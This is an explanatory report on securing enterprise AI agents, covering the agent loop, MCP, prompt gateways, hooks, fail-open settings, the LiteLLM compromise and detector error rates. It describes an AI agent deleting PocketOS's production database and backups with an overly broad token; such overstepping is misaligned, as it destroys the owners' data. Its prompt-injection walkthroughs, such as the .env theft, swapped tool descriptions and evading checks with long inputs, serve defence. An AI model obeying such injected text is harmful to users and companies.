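# Prompt Gateways and Agent Sandboxes in Enterprise Security

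## How AI agents are attacked and what security teams already run

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the results and deciding on the next step. A tool can run a command, open a file, query a database or send an email. An agent on a developer's laptop runs with the developer's privileges, so anyone who can steer the agent can do much of what the developer can do. Companies have started to control agents with prompt gateways and sandboxes, and to connect both to the systems where they already collect security records.

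A prompt gateway inspects the traffic between an agent, its model and its tools, and can log, change or block it. Vendors also sell it as an AI gateway, an LLM gateway or an AI firewall. An agent sandbox limits which files an agent's code can reach, which programs it can run and which addresses it can connect to. Because these limits are enforced outside the model, they hold whatever text the model has read, provided the sandbox has no vulnerabilities.

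### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software, the ordinary program around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a text called the prompt. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the agent software runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

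Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write much the same procedure as an algorithm. In simplified form, with M standing for the list of messages:

1. Set M to the system prompt (the standing instructions) followed by the user's prompt.
2. Run the model on M, and append its output to M.
3. If the output is a tool call, run the tool and append the result to M.
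4. Return to step 2, unless the task is finished or the loop has reached its maximum number of steps.

Nearly all the attacks described below work because there is only one M. It holds the company's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools returned, including web pages written by strangers, and the model's next action depends on all of it. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw and three similar ones) and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in this way. Operating systems dealt with a comparable problem long ago by giving each running program its own memory, but the researchers found no deliberate attempt at an equivalent in these agents.

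Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was calling it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the developer kits a month. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the user runs a host application, which creates clients that each connect to exactly one MCP server. The server offers the tools and may run on the same computer or on the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the part it needs.

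An exchange has two main steps. The client sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of its inputs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool called with the input "New York", for which the server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The agent software then adds that line to M.

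The protocol leaves the choice of tool to the model. Under its specification, a human should always be able to deny a call, but this is a recommendation that the protocol cannot enforce. Tool descriptions are another weak point because they also go into M, so whoever runs an MCP server can put text in front of the model before it has called any tool. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The wording of the malicious tool's description was enough to make the agent expose the user's messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and swapped it after the second use.

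### Why a model follows instructions it finds in a web page

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the text arrives in the user's prompt, for example when a developer pastes in a prompt from a forum without reading it through. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in something the agent will read.

Microsoft gives an example of indirect injection in the documentation for Defender, its endpoint security product. A coding agent fetches a software project's documentation page to answer a question. The page contains a hidden instruction to read the local .env file and post its contents to an outside address. (A .env file is a text file that stores a project's settings, often including database passwords and access keys.) The agent software runs the fetch and appends the page, including the hidden text, to M. On the next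 pass through the loop, the model requests the .env file, and its contents are also added to M. On the pass after that, the model requests a connection to the attacker's address to send the secrets, although a single shell command could both read and send the file. In Microsoft's example, Defender blocks the attempt, which depends on Defender recognizing the hidden text as malicious.

The model can go along with this even though the agent software labels the messages. Codex, for example, gives each message a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with the system's instructions at the top. But before the model processes a prompt, software converts it into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model predicts each next token from the ones so far. The role labels are tokens in the same sequence. The model has learned in training to give them weight, but nothing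 outside the model makes it do so.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. It used probes to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text, and found that models assign roles by how the text sounds rather than how it is labeled. A command on a web page that reads like something a user would type is represented in the same internal region as real user text. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model had produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. If this is right, better labels will help only to the extent that the model attends to them.

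In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine cannot treat the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Training models to favor instructions over data, marking the data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add that separation to a technology that lacks it.

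This carefully worded argument is based on how the models work, and it does not prove that eliminating attacks is impossible. Attacks can still become rarer, though how much rarer has to be measured. A security team still has to plan for the attacks that get through, so David C puts more weight on non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, named it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material. David C agrees about the cause but considers the comparison dangerous, worrying that developers will expect a fix as good as the one for SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people take the name to mean jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into saying something its maker forbids, such as a recipe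 for napalm. Developers who make this mistake will reasonably decide that prompt injection is somebody else's problem.

### Three forms of misuse

Attacks through injected text get the most attention. Security people have long called this pattern the "confused deputy", in which a program with broad privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

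An employee can also abuse an agent. In another of the Directorate's hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the person asking does. A legitimate administrator might make the same request, and it contains no hidden text or deceptive phrasing, so a detector that looks for injected instructions has very little to find.

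Agents can also overstep without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy that developers use for testing, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to solve it on its own. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions on the company's cloud platform. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. The details of what the agent was attempting rest largely on Crane's word, but giving a token overly broad permissions is a familiar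 mistake, and a person or a badly written script could have done the same damage with it.

For theft in particular, Willison offers a simple test. An agent is open to it when three things come together:

- it has access to private data
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- it has some way to send data out

The coding agent in Microsoft's example meets all three conditions, with the .env file, the documentation page and the connection to an outside address. Removing any one of them would prevent this theft, but outside connections are hard to remove because they aren't always obvious. Loading an image can send out stolen data in the image's web address, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and so to create the three conditions without noticing.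 GitHub's MCP server met all three by itself, because it could read public issues (which anyone can file), access private code repositories, and publish text by opening pull requests (proposed changes to code).

The test covers only theft, but an agent can delete logs or a database without sending data to anyone. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar cites a broader version called the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. This version also covers sabotage by an attacker. It would not have protected PocketOS, because by Crane's account no hostile input was involved.

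By June 2025, Willison had listed well over a dozen products in which people had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the data's route out without making the model any harder to confuse. McKerchar, writing in 2026, calls the threat "still mostly theory", in the sense that the best-known cases are demonstrations, but cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many agents followed the injected instructions.

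### What the security team already has

A company that adopts agents usually already runs security software. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches processes, files and network connections on each computer and raises an alert when they look like an attack. Security information and event management (SIEM) collects records from EDR, firewalls, sign-in systems and cloud services in a central store, where analysts search them and match them against detection rules. Extended detection and response (XDR) overlaps with both. It combines signals from computers, identities, email and cloud services into incidents and can act on them, for instance by cutting a laptop off from the network. The security operations center (SOC) is the team that investigates the alerts. Data loss prevention tools look for sensitive material, such as customer records or card numbers, on its way out of the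 company and can stop the transfer.

These tools are more useful against a hijacked agent than one might expect. McKerchar points out that an attacker who controls an agent still has to act on a computer, for example by starting a process, writing a file or opening a connection, and that EDR already covers the limited set of techniques for doing harm this way. If injected text makes an agent download and run a trojan, EDR can catch the trojan without analyzing the prompt. Sophos sells this kind of software, but the point does not depend on that. The argument fails for agents that run on a supplier's servers, where the company has no computer to monitor, and it is weaker when the harmful action is an ordinary one.

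The .env theft would look almost ordinary in an EDR record. EDR on the developer's laptop could record that the agent's process, under the developer's account, read a file in the project folder and then connected to an outside address, but coding agents do both all day. An analyst can find the process, the program that started it, the command and the destination. The record does not contain the sentence on the web page that triggered the theft, because that sentence went into M, and EDR does not collect M. The same entries would appear if the developer had asked for the file to go to that address, or if the agent had decided on its own that sending it would help. McKerchar gives the example of a command that deletes the wrong folder, which EDR would not flag because nothing about the command is malicious.

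The identity recorded in a log can also be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that in the procurement case, the attacker's payments go through under a trusted agent's name, so the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

To find out why an agent acted, an analyst needs the agent's messages and tool calls as well as the process record, but often nobody has kept the messages and tool calls. MCP leaves audit logging to whoever builds the software, and the NSA reports that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. Logging everything makes review harder. The Directorate warns that agents' logs are very large, repetitive and loosely structured, so an analyst can easily miss one line of hidden text from a documentation page.

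## Where a prompt gateway intercepts traffic

A prompt gateway can intercept the messages and tool calls missing from an EDR record on their way to the model, on their way to the tools, or within the agent software itself. The choice of location matters because a detector can only judge text that reaches it.

### One request through a proxy

The easiest arrangement to picture is a proxy, a server between a company's agents and the model providers. LiteLLM and Bifrost are open-source proxies. The security company Palo Alto Networks released its own in July 2026, and *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) describes it as a single enforcement point for traffic to models, to MCP servers and between agents.

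Suppose the coding agent from the .env example uses a proxy. The developer asks about a project's documentation, and the agent software sends M, the list of messages, to the proxy's address instead of the provider's. A typical proxy then does the following:

1. It authenticates the request. The agent presents a key that the proxy issued (a "virtual key"), and the proxy looks up which user or team it belongs to. The provider's real key stays on the proxy.
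2. It chooses a model. The proxy checks which models the team may use and whether it has budget left, then picks a provider. It can switch to another provider during an outage.
3. It checks the prompt. A detector reads M, and the proxy forwards, edits or rejects the request.
4. It attaches the provider's key and calls the model.
5. It checks the reply, including any tool calls the model has asked for.
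6. It writes a log entry with the user, the model, the cost and the time taken, and in some setups the full text.

All six steps repeat on every pass through the agent loop. On the first pass, M holds only the developer's harmless question. The model asks for the documentation page, and the agent software fetches it directly from the web, bypassing the proxy. The page and its hidden instruction reach the proxy inside M on the second pass, so the detector can catch them at step 3, before the model has read them. If it misses them, step 5 offers another chance when the model asks for the .env file. By the third pass, M contains the passwords, and rejecting the request that carries it keeps them from the model provider and stops the loop.

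A single shell command that both reads the file and sends it away is harder to stop. The proxy handles the command once, as text in the model's reply, and the connection that carries the secrets out doesn't pass through the proxy.

A proxy also cannot inspect a request that takes another route. A developer with a personal provider key can point an agent directly at the provider, and a model running on a laptop makes no outside request. MCP traffic also bypasses the proxy unless the company routes it through. The team that runs the proxy controls its rules but needs network restrictions to make people use it. Palo Alto Networks advertises its gateway as a way to discover unapproved AI use, but that use is the least likely to go through a gateway. Palo Alto Networks' own figures on the growth of MCP activity come from its firewalls.

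### At the network edge and in the browser

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, sells a filter that examines prompts on their way into a company's own AI application. The website's owner sets the rules. The filter suits public chatbots because everything an attacker types arrives as web traffic from outside. In a scenario Microsoft describes, an attacker sends a public support bot a series of prompts to find out which tools and data it has, and then extracts customer records.

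In another of Microsoft's scenarios, a finance agent processes every email sent to an invoice mailbox, and an attacker hides instructions in an email that looks like an invoice. The email never passes through the website, so a filter there can't examine it. The filter also can't examine a poisoned document that an agent opens after a harmless prompt has gone through. An attacker who finds the application server's own address can bypass the filter too, unless the server refuses direct connections.

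A prompt gateway can use a browser check to catch employees pasting company data into chatbots. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) announces a browser extension that monitors and controls AI use and ties it to the user and the computer. A web proxy makes similar checks on the network, but it has to decrypt the traffic, so every device needs the company's certificate. The IT department controls both the extension and the proxy on the devices it manages. A desktop app or an agent in a terminal bypasses the extension, and a personal phone bypasses both. Both checks are also better at stopping leaks than at controlling agents, because an agent running on the provider's servers can call tools and read web pages without that traffic passing through the employee's browser.

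### A callback from the model's provider

The provider can reach that traffic. According to *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026), Anthropic introduced a checkpoint for business customers of its Claude models on August 5, 2026. The checkpoint is a hook, a defined point in an agent's loop where the agent sends its data to outside software and can wait for a verdict. In this case, Anthropic's servers send the data. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* explains that when a user submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server the customer has chosen, and the model receives the request only if that server answers "allow".

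Prisma AIRS can act as the customer's server. According to Palo Alto Networks, an administrator enters the Prisma address and a key in Claude's settings, then copies a signing secret into Prisma so Prisma can verify that requests come from Anthropic. Prisma applies the customer's existing data loss prevention policies and also checks for prompt injection.

The callback needs no software on employees' devices. It covers the Claude website, the Claude Code coding agent, Slack and the other Claude products in the company's account. Employees therefore can't avoid it by switching browsers, but they can by switching to a personal account. The callback doesn't cover software the company builds on Claude's developer platform, or Claude models used through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

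The customer's server receives the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and text extracted from attachments. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* lists what Anthropic withholds, including system prompts, tool definitions and raw files. A screenshot of a confidential document therefore goes through uninspected. In an attack like the WhatsApp demonstration, where the malicious text was in a tool's description, a detector on the customer's server would never receive the description and could only react once the model acted on that text.

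In September 2026, Anthropic's documented callback fired only before the model ran. The customer's server saw a tool call only in the next copy of the conversation, by which time a harmful call could have finished. By November, Anthropic had added a second event, which holds the model's tool calls until the server returns a verdict. One verdict covers all the calls in a reply, so the server cannot allow some and deny the rest. The text of a final answer still reaches the user unchecked. If it contains a link with stolen data in the address, the server receives that text only with the user's next prompt, which may be after the user has clicked the link.

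The server can allow or deny a request but cannot edit it. Because every request carries the whole conversation, a server that evaluates all of it will keep denying requests until someone removes the offending text. In Claude Code, the user has to rewind to the prompt that first introduced the text.

Only the owners of the company's Claude account can configure the callback. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes settings that exempt people in chosen roles or inspect only a percentage of requests. Requests outside that percentage go to the model uninspected, even if the company has chosen to block requests when its server fails. Palo Alto Networks can keep its promise to classify every prompt before it reaches the model only if the customer exempts nobody, inspects 100% of requests and blocks requests when the server fails.

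### Checks before a tool call

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, can have an outside service approve or block each tool call before the agent makes it. The service receives the tool's name and description, the exact inputs, the recent chat, earlier tool outputs and the agent's stated reason for the call. Microsoft's sample request for developers shows why it is useful to check at this point. A user asks the agent to email a customer, John Doe. The agent's planned email is addressed to him but also blind-copies hacker@evil.com, so the service blocks it.

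This check can work without finding the injected text. The service can compare the email with what the user asked for, whether the email resulted from a poisoned document, an employee's deliberate act or the agent's mistake. A harmful call that matches the user's request is still hard to catch, as with the insider's request to clean up the firewall logs. The check also doesn't cover the agent's final reply to the user.

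Copilot Studio makes these calls only for agents in which a model plans the steps, and Microsoft warns that older "classic" agents do not trigger them. A Microsoft Power Platform administrator sets up the connection and can remove it. The outside service can be Defender, a system the customer built or another vendor's product. CrowdStrike's product, for instance, compares the tool's name and inputs with the customer's policy.

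Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents, has a gateway that similarly checks both tool calls and their results. According to a newsletter post by Trent, it covers calls through Work IQ (Microsoft's MCP servers for Microsoft 365 data) and through other MCP servers the company has registered with Agent 365. It doesn't check calls that reach a tool some other way. The default rule only records detections, so administrators have to write their own rules to block anything. Trent suggests blocking a few high-confidence threats first and adding more later. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, suggests a blocking rule for all agents with every protection turned on. Which approach is safer depends on how often the detectors are wrong, and neither author gives an error rate.

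### Hooks on the computer

A coding agent on a laptop runs most of its tools locally, so the agent software is the best place to intercept a tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines Claude Code's hooks as commands, web requests and other actions that run automatically at specific points in a session. Hooks work the same way in the terminal, a code editor and the desktop app. Security software can register hooks at these points and have the agent wait.

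Microsoft Defender uses three of them. In the .env example, they come up in this order:

- At the user prompt, Defender scans what the developer typed. It could catch a malicious prompt pasted from a forum here, but this developer's question is harmless.
- Before a tool call, it scans the request. The first one is to fetch a documentation page, which is normal.
- After the tool has run, it scans the response. The page now contains the hidden instruction, and in Microsoft's example this is where Defender detects it.

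If Defender misses the hidden text, it can still scan the later requests to read the .env file and to connect to the attacker's address. It is less likely to catch the attack there, because it scans for prompt injection and a request to read a project file need not contain any injected wording. The scan after a tool call also comes too late to prevent what the tool did. This is harmless if the tool fetched a page, but only the scan before the call could stop a command that deletes a database.

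Hooks don't capture everything a command sets off. If the agent runs a script, the hooks send Defender the request to run it and later the output. Ordinary EDR has to detect what the script does in between.

Defender can use only the hooks that an agent's maker has built. In June 2026, Microsoft listed two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI (GitHub's assistant for the terminal). By November 3, Scalzi could also list OpenAI's Codex CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. For agents without hooks, Scalzi describes a separate setting that inspects their network requests. Administrators have to deploy it with a script because the standard policy in Intune, Microsoft's device management service, turns on only the hook inspection.

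The feature still supports only four agents, and its other requirements limit it further. According to Microsoft's June setup instructions, it requires Windows with Defender as the active antivirus, so it doesn't work for agents on Macs or Linux servers. In November it was still available only on computers that receive Beta versions of Defender's updates. Scalzi advises testing it on a limited number of devices first.

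Company administrators choose between audit mode, which records a detection and lets the action continue, and block mode, which stops it. Defender's tamper protection guards this setting against unauthorized changes. CrowdStrike connects to Claude Code more simply, through a few lines in the agent's settings file. Anyone who can edit that file can remove the lines, and if the developer can edit it, a hijacked agent probably can too. The company needs to keep these lines in a file that only administrators can change.

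### Delay, time limits and failure

An agent has to wait for each verdict. With its callback, Anthropic requests one before each run of the model and again before each tool call, so a task with 100 sequential tool calls needs about 200 checks. If each check takes a fifth of a second, they add about 40 seconds. Palo Alto Networks advertises "sub-millisecond routing latency" for its gateway, but routing takes less time than detection, and the company gives no figure for its detectors. Microsoft calls the delay from Defender's hooks minimal but doesn't give a figure either.

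Every caller also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if no answer comes. A control that fails open lets the action proceed, and one that fails closed stops it. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft tells developers that their service must answer in under 1,000 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the agent acts as if the answer were "allow" and runs the tool. That limit covers network travel as well as analysis, which leaves little time for a slow detector such as a second language model.

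Microsoft's instructions are not entirely consistent on whether a company can change this. Administrators can choose to allow or block the tool when the service is late or returns an error, and the default is to allow it. But the instructions also state, without exception, that the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second. That statement probably describes the default. A company that chooses blocking should test it with a service that deliberately answers late.

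Anthropic's callback times out after five seconds by default and ten at most, and it also fails open unless the customer changes the setting. Long conversations can cause failures too, because they can run to several megabytes, and two common kinds of web server software reject requests over 1 megabyte and 100 kilobytes, respectively, by default. Anthropic treats the rejection as a failed check, so under the default setting the prompt goes to the model uninspected. An insider could exploit this by attaching a long document before making a forbidden request.

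If a server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and applies the customer's failure setting to every request the server would have inspected. It waits ten minutes before it starts testing whether the server has recovered. By default, these requests go through uninspected across the whole company. If the company has chosen to block on failure, nobody whose requests are subject to inspection can use Claude until the server recovers or an administrator intervenes. Failing open helps an attacker only if they can slow or break the checker, whereas any ordinary outage makes failing closed disruptive. That may be why both companies default to "allow", but it is a poor default for an agent that can move money or delete data.

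If a proxy goes down, the agents behind it lose access to their models, so it fails closed regardless of what its operators intended. If only the detector inside it goes down, the proxy can still forward requests, and operators have to decide in advance whether it should.

Replies raise another timing problem because models usually stream them piece by piece. A gateway can hold back the whole reply until the detector has scanned it, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. It can also release the text as it arrives, but it cannot take back what it has already sent. Anthropic's callback has this limitation when a reply contains text followed by a tool call. A denial stops the tool call, but the user has already received the text before it. Streaming is less of a problem for tool calls, since an agent normally needs the complete call before running it.

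### The gateway as a target

A proxy collects every team's provider keys and the text of every prompt, including any passwords and customer records that people and agents put there. It can also change the model's replies. Agents run the tool calls in those replies, so an attacker who controls the proxy can write tool calls for every agent behind it.

In March 2026, attackers broke into LiteLLM, whose software is both a gateway and a library that developers build into their own programs. According to *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's automated build system fetched the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner, to scan each release. Attackers had compromised Trivy. The scan ran in the same environment as the steps that publish releases, so the altered scanner could read the long-lived publishing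 credentials stored there.

With those credentials, the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) locates the malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The second version also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables (settings where companies often keep provider keys), encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that only looked like LiteLLM's.

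FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the malware. An MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had pulled in the new litellm version as a dependency, without any engineer choosing to install it. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

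LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the index and publishes a timeline. LiteLLM itself warns anyone who installed the software before 16:00 UTC that day. PyPI also counts more than 119,000 downloads, which overstates the number of victims because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Mercor, a recruiting company that works with AI developers, confirmed a security incident and described itself as one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

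Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. These accounts do not describe anyone stealing stored prompts. The attackers wanted credentials and reached them by exploiting how people install the software. Locking each package to a specific version would have kept the malware out of existing installations. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release, which would have been long enough here.

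A month later, attackers targeted the gateway directly. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, disclose a flaw in the code that checks incoming keys, the first step in the request path. Without a valid login, an attacker could use SQL injection, sending a specially written key that reached LiteLLM's database as part of a command. The flaw was also in version 1.83.0, which LiteLLM had released as the clean version after the March attack. The security firm Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it about 36 hours after the advisory appeared in a global database, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). The attacker knew how LiteLLM's database was laid out and targeted the tables holding virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's configuration.

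A server that only answers callbacks is a less valuable target because it doesn't need the provider's keys and can't rewrite what the model sends back. But it does receive the conversations, so an attacker who broke in could read them and approve requests that the server should deny.

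## How prompt injection detectors work and how often they fail

A prompt gateway uses a detector to determine whether a piece of text or a tool call is malicious. Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and the gateway flags anything that scores at or above a threshold, often 0.5. Vendors tend to run several types of detector side by side because each type misses different attacks.

### Four types of detector

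A pattern rule searches text for fixed phrases or for strings with a certain structure. The text either matches or doesn't, so there is no score, and the check takes almost no time. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote a simple set of rules covering phrases that override instructions, requests for the system prompt, role-play and encoded text. On ordinary test prompts, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of the injections. They also flagged 23% of 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks. Rules can raise false alarms because harmless text, such as a training course on prompt injection, uses much the same vocabulary as an attack. They can miss injections because an attacker can reword a request in many ways. These rules were only a baseline for comparison. A vendor's longer list would catch more injections but would probably raise more false alarms too.

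A trained classifier is a small language model that developers have fine-tuned on thousands of texts labeled harmless or malicious. It scores a text for each label. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a widely used example, comes in two versions, whose main parts have 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both are small enough to check every tool output without much delay.

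Many classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. With a longer document, the software either cuts off the end or splits the text into segments and uses the highest score. If it cuts off the end, the agent's model may still receive text that the classifier never checked. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) tested four common classifiers, including both versions of Prompt Guard 2, and found that overlong inputs could get malicious text past them while the model still acted on it. Splitting makes false alarms more likely because any segment can trigger one. If each segment independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of setting off the detector.

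The third type is a second language model acting as a judge. The gateway gives the judge the text and a question, and can also include the user's request for comparison. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked two general-purpose models whether a tool's output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability that the model's answer would begin with "Yes" rather than "No".

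The judge's mistakes depend heavily on the question it is asked. Liu asked about actions, and one of the judges caught more than 60% of attacks hidden in code but only 1% of attacks that tampered with the answer to the user's own request. A judge is also a language model reading an attacker's text, so an injection can target the judge as well as the agent.

Judges are also slow. Liu's had 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the best small classifier in the same test. Cloudflare runs Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text safe or unsafe and names a category, in parallel with its check for personal data. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that each analysis has two seconds, after which the filter uses whichever results are ready, so a judge that takes longer has no influence on the verdict. Llama Guard's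 categories are topics such as hate and violence, and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught only 42% of the injections in Shire and Kim's ordinary test set. Cloudflare had not yet added detection of prompt injection when Radwan and Deschamps wrote, so buyers should check whether a product that "scans prompts" scans for injection.

The last type of detector looks for the data an attacker would steal, rather than for the attack. Software can quickly and precisely match secrets that have a recognizable format. Payment card numbers, for example, have a fixed range of lengths and a check digit calculated from the other digits, and many cloud access keys begin with the same few letters. In the .env example, the software could flag the passwords when they appear in M, the agent's list of messages, however they got there. But a match doesn't show whether a key is live or a dummy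 from a tutorial, and about one in ten random numbers of the right length has a valid check digit. Matching also fails when the agent has encoded or summarized the data. A merger plan has no fixed format, so finding one requires a trained classifier or a list of the company's own documents.

### Measuring the errors

A detector makes two kinds of error, and each has its own denominator:

- The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that it flags: flagged attacks ÷ all attacks.
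- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of attacks" therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at 1% and compare how many attacks each detector catches. Confirming a rate that low takes many harmless queries. *PVDetector* (2026) set its thresholds so that at most one of 100 harmless queries raised an alarm, but a threshold with a true false positive rate of 3% would pass that check about one time in five.

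Liu's October 2026 test comes closest to what a gateway handles in practice, because it used the outputs of agents' tools instead of isolated prompts. Two existing agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without any model, so every output was harmless by construction, then planted known attacks in the data and ran the calls again. Liu counted any output that changed as injected, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged at least one of its harmless outputs.

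Results for seven of the fifteen detectors are below, in percent. False alarm rates use each detector's default threshold, and detection rates use a threshold that gives 1% false positives. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
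|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

A company that chose a detector from the table by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which would then block most of its agents' tasks. For example, PIGuard flagged a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password, giving it the maximum score of 1.00. At a threshold that limited such false alarms to 1%, PIGuard missed nearly every AgentDojo attack.

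Liu traces this to the training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, so the test resembled its training. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had been trained on and 56% of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect that attack in a new setting. The training data that Liu checked for Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, contained none of the benchmarks' attack texts. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions.

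At a 1% false positive rate, the two judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. The best small classifiers caught more and cost much less. Liu tried only one question, so a better one might narrow the gap. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of injected instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. Missing these may do little damage, but a company shouldn't assume that its detector flags every instruction from a stranger.

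Shire and Kim found that their best classifier often raised false alarms on harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. It scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged items that are malicious. Its false positive rate was about 1% on ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% on the security-related ones, which came from public collections. No threshold solved this, because the classifier gave many of these prompts scores close to 1. Any threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more still flagged at least 23% of them. Shire and Kim picked the topics to be difficult, so most departments would see far fewer false alarms. SOC analysts who ask an agent to explain phishing emails might see a rate close to the one in the study.

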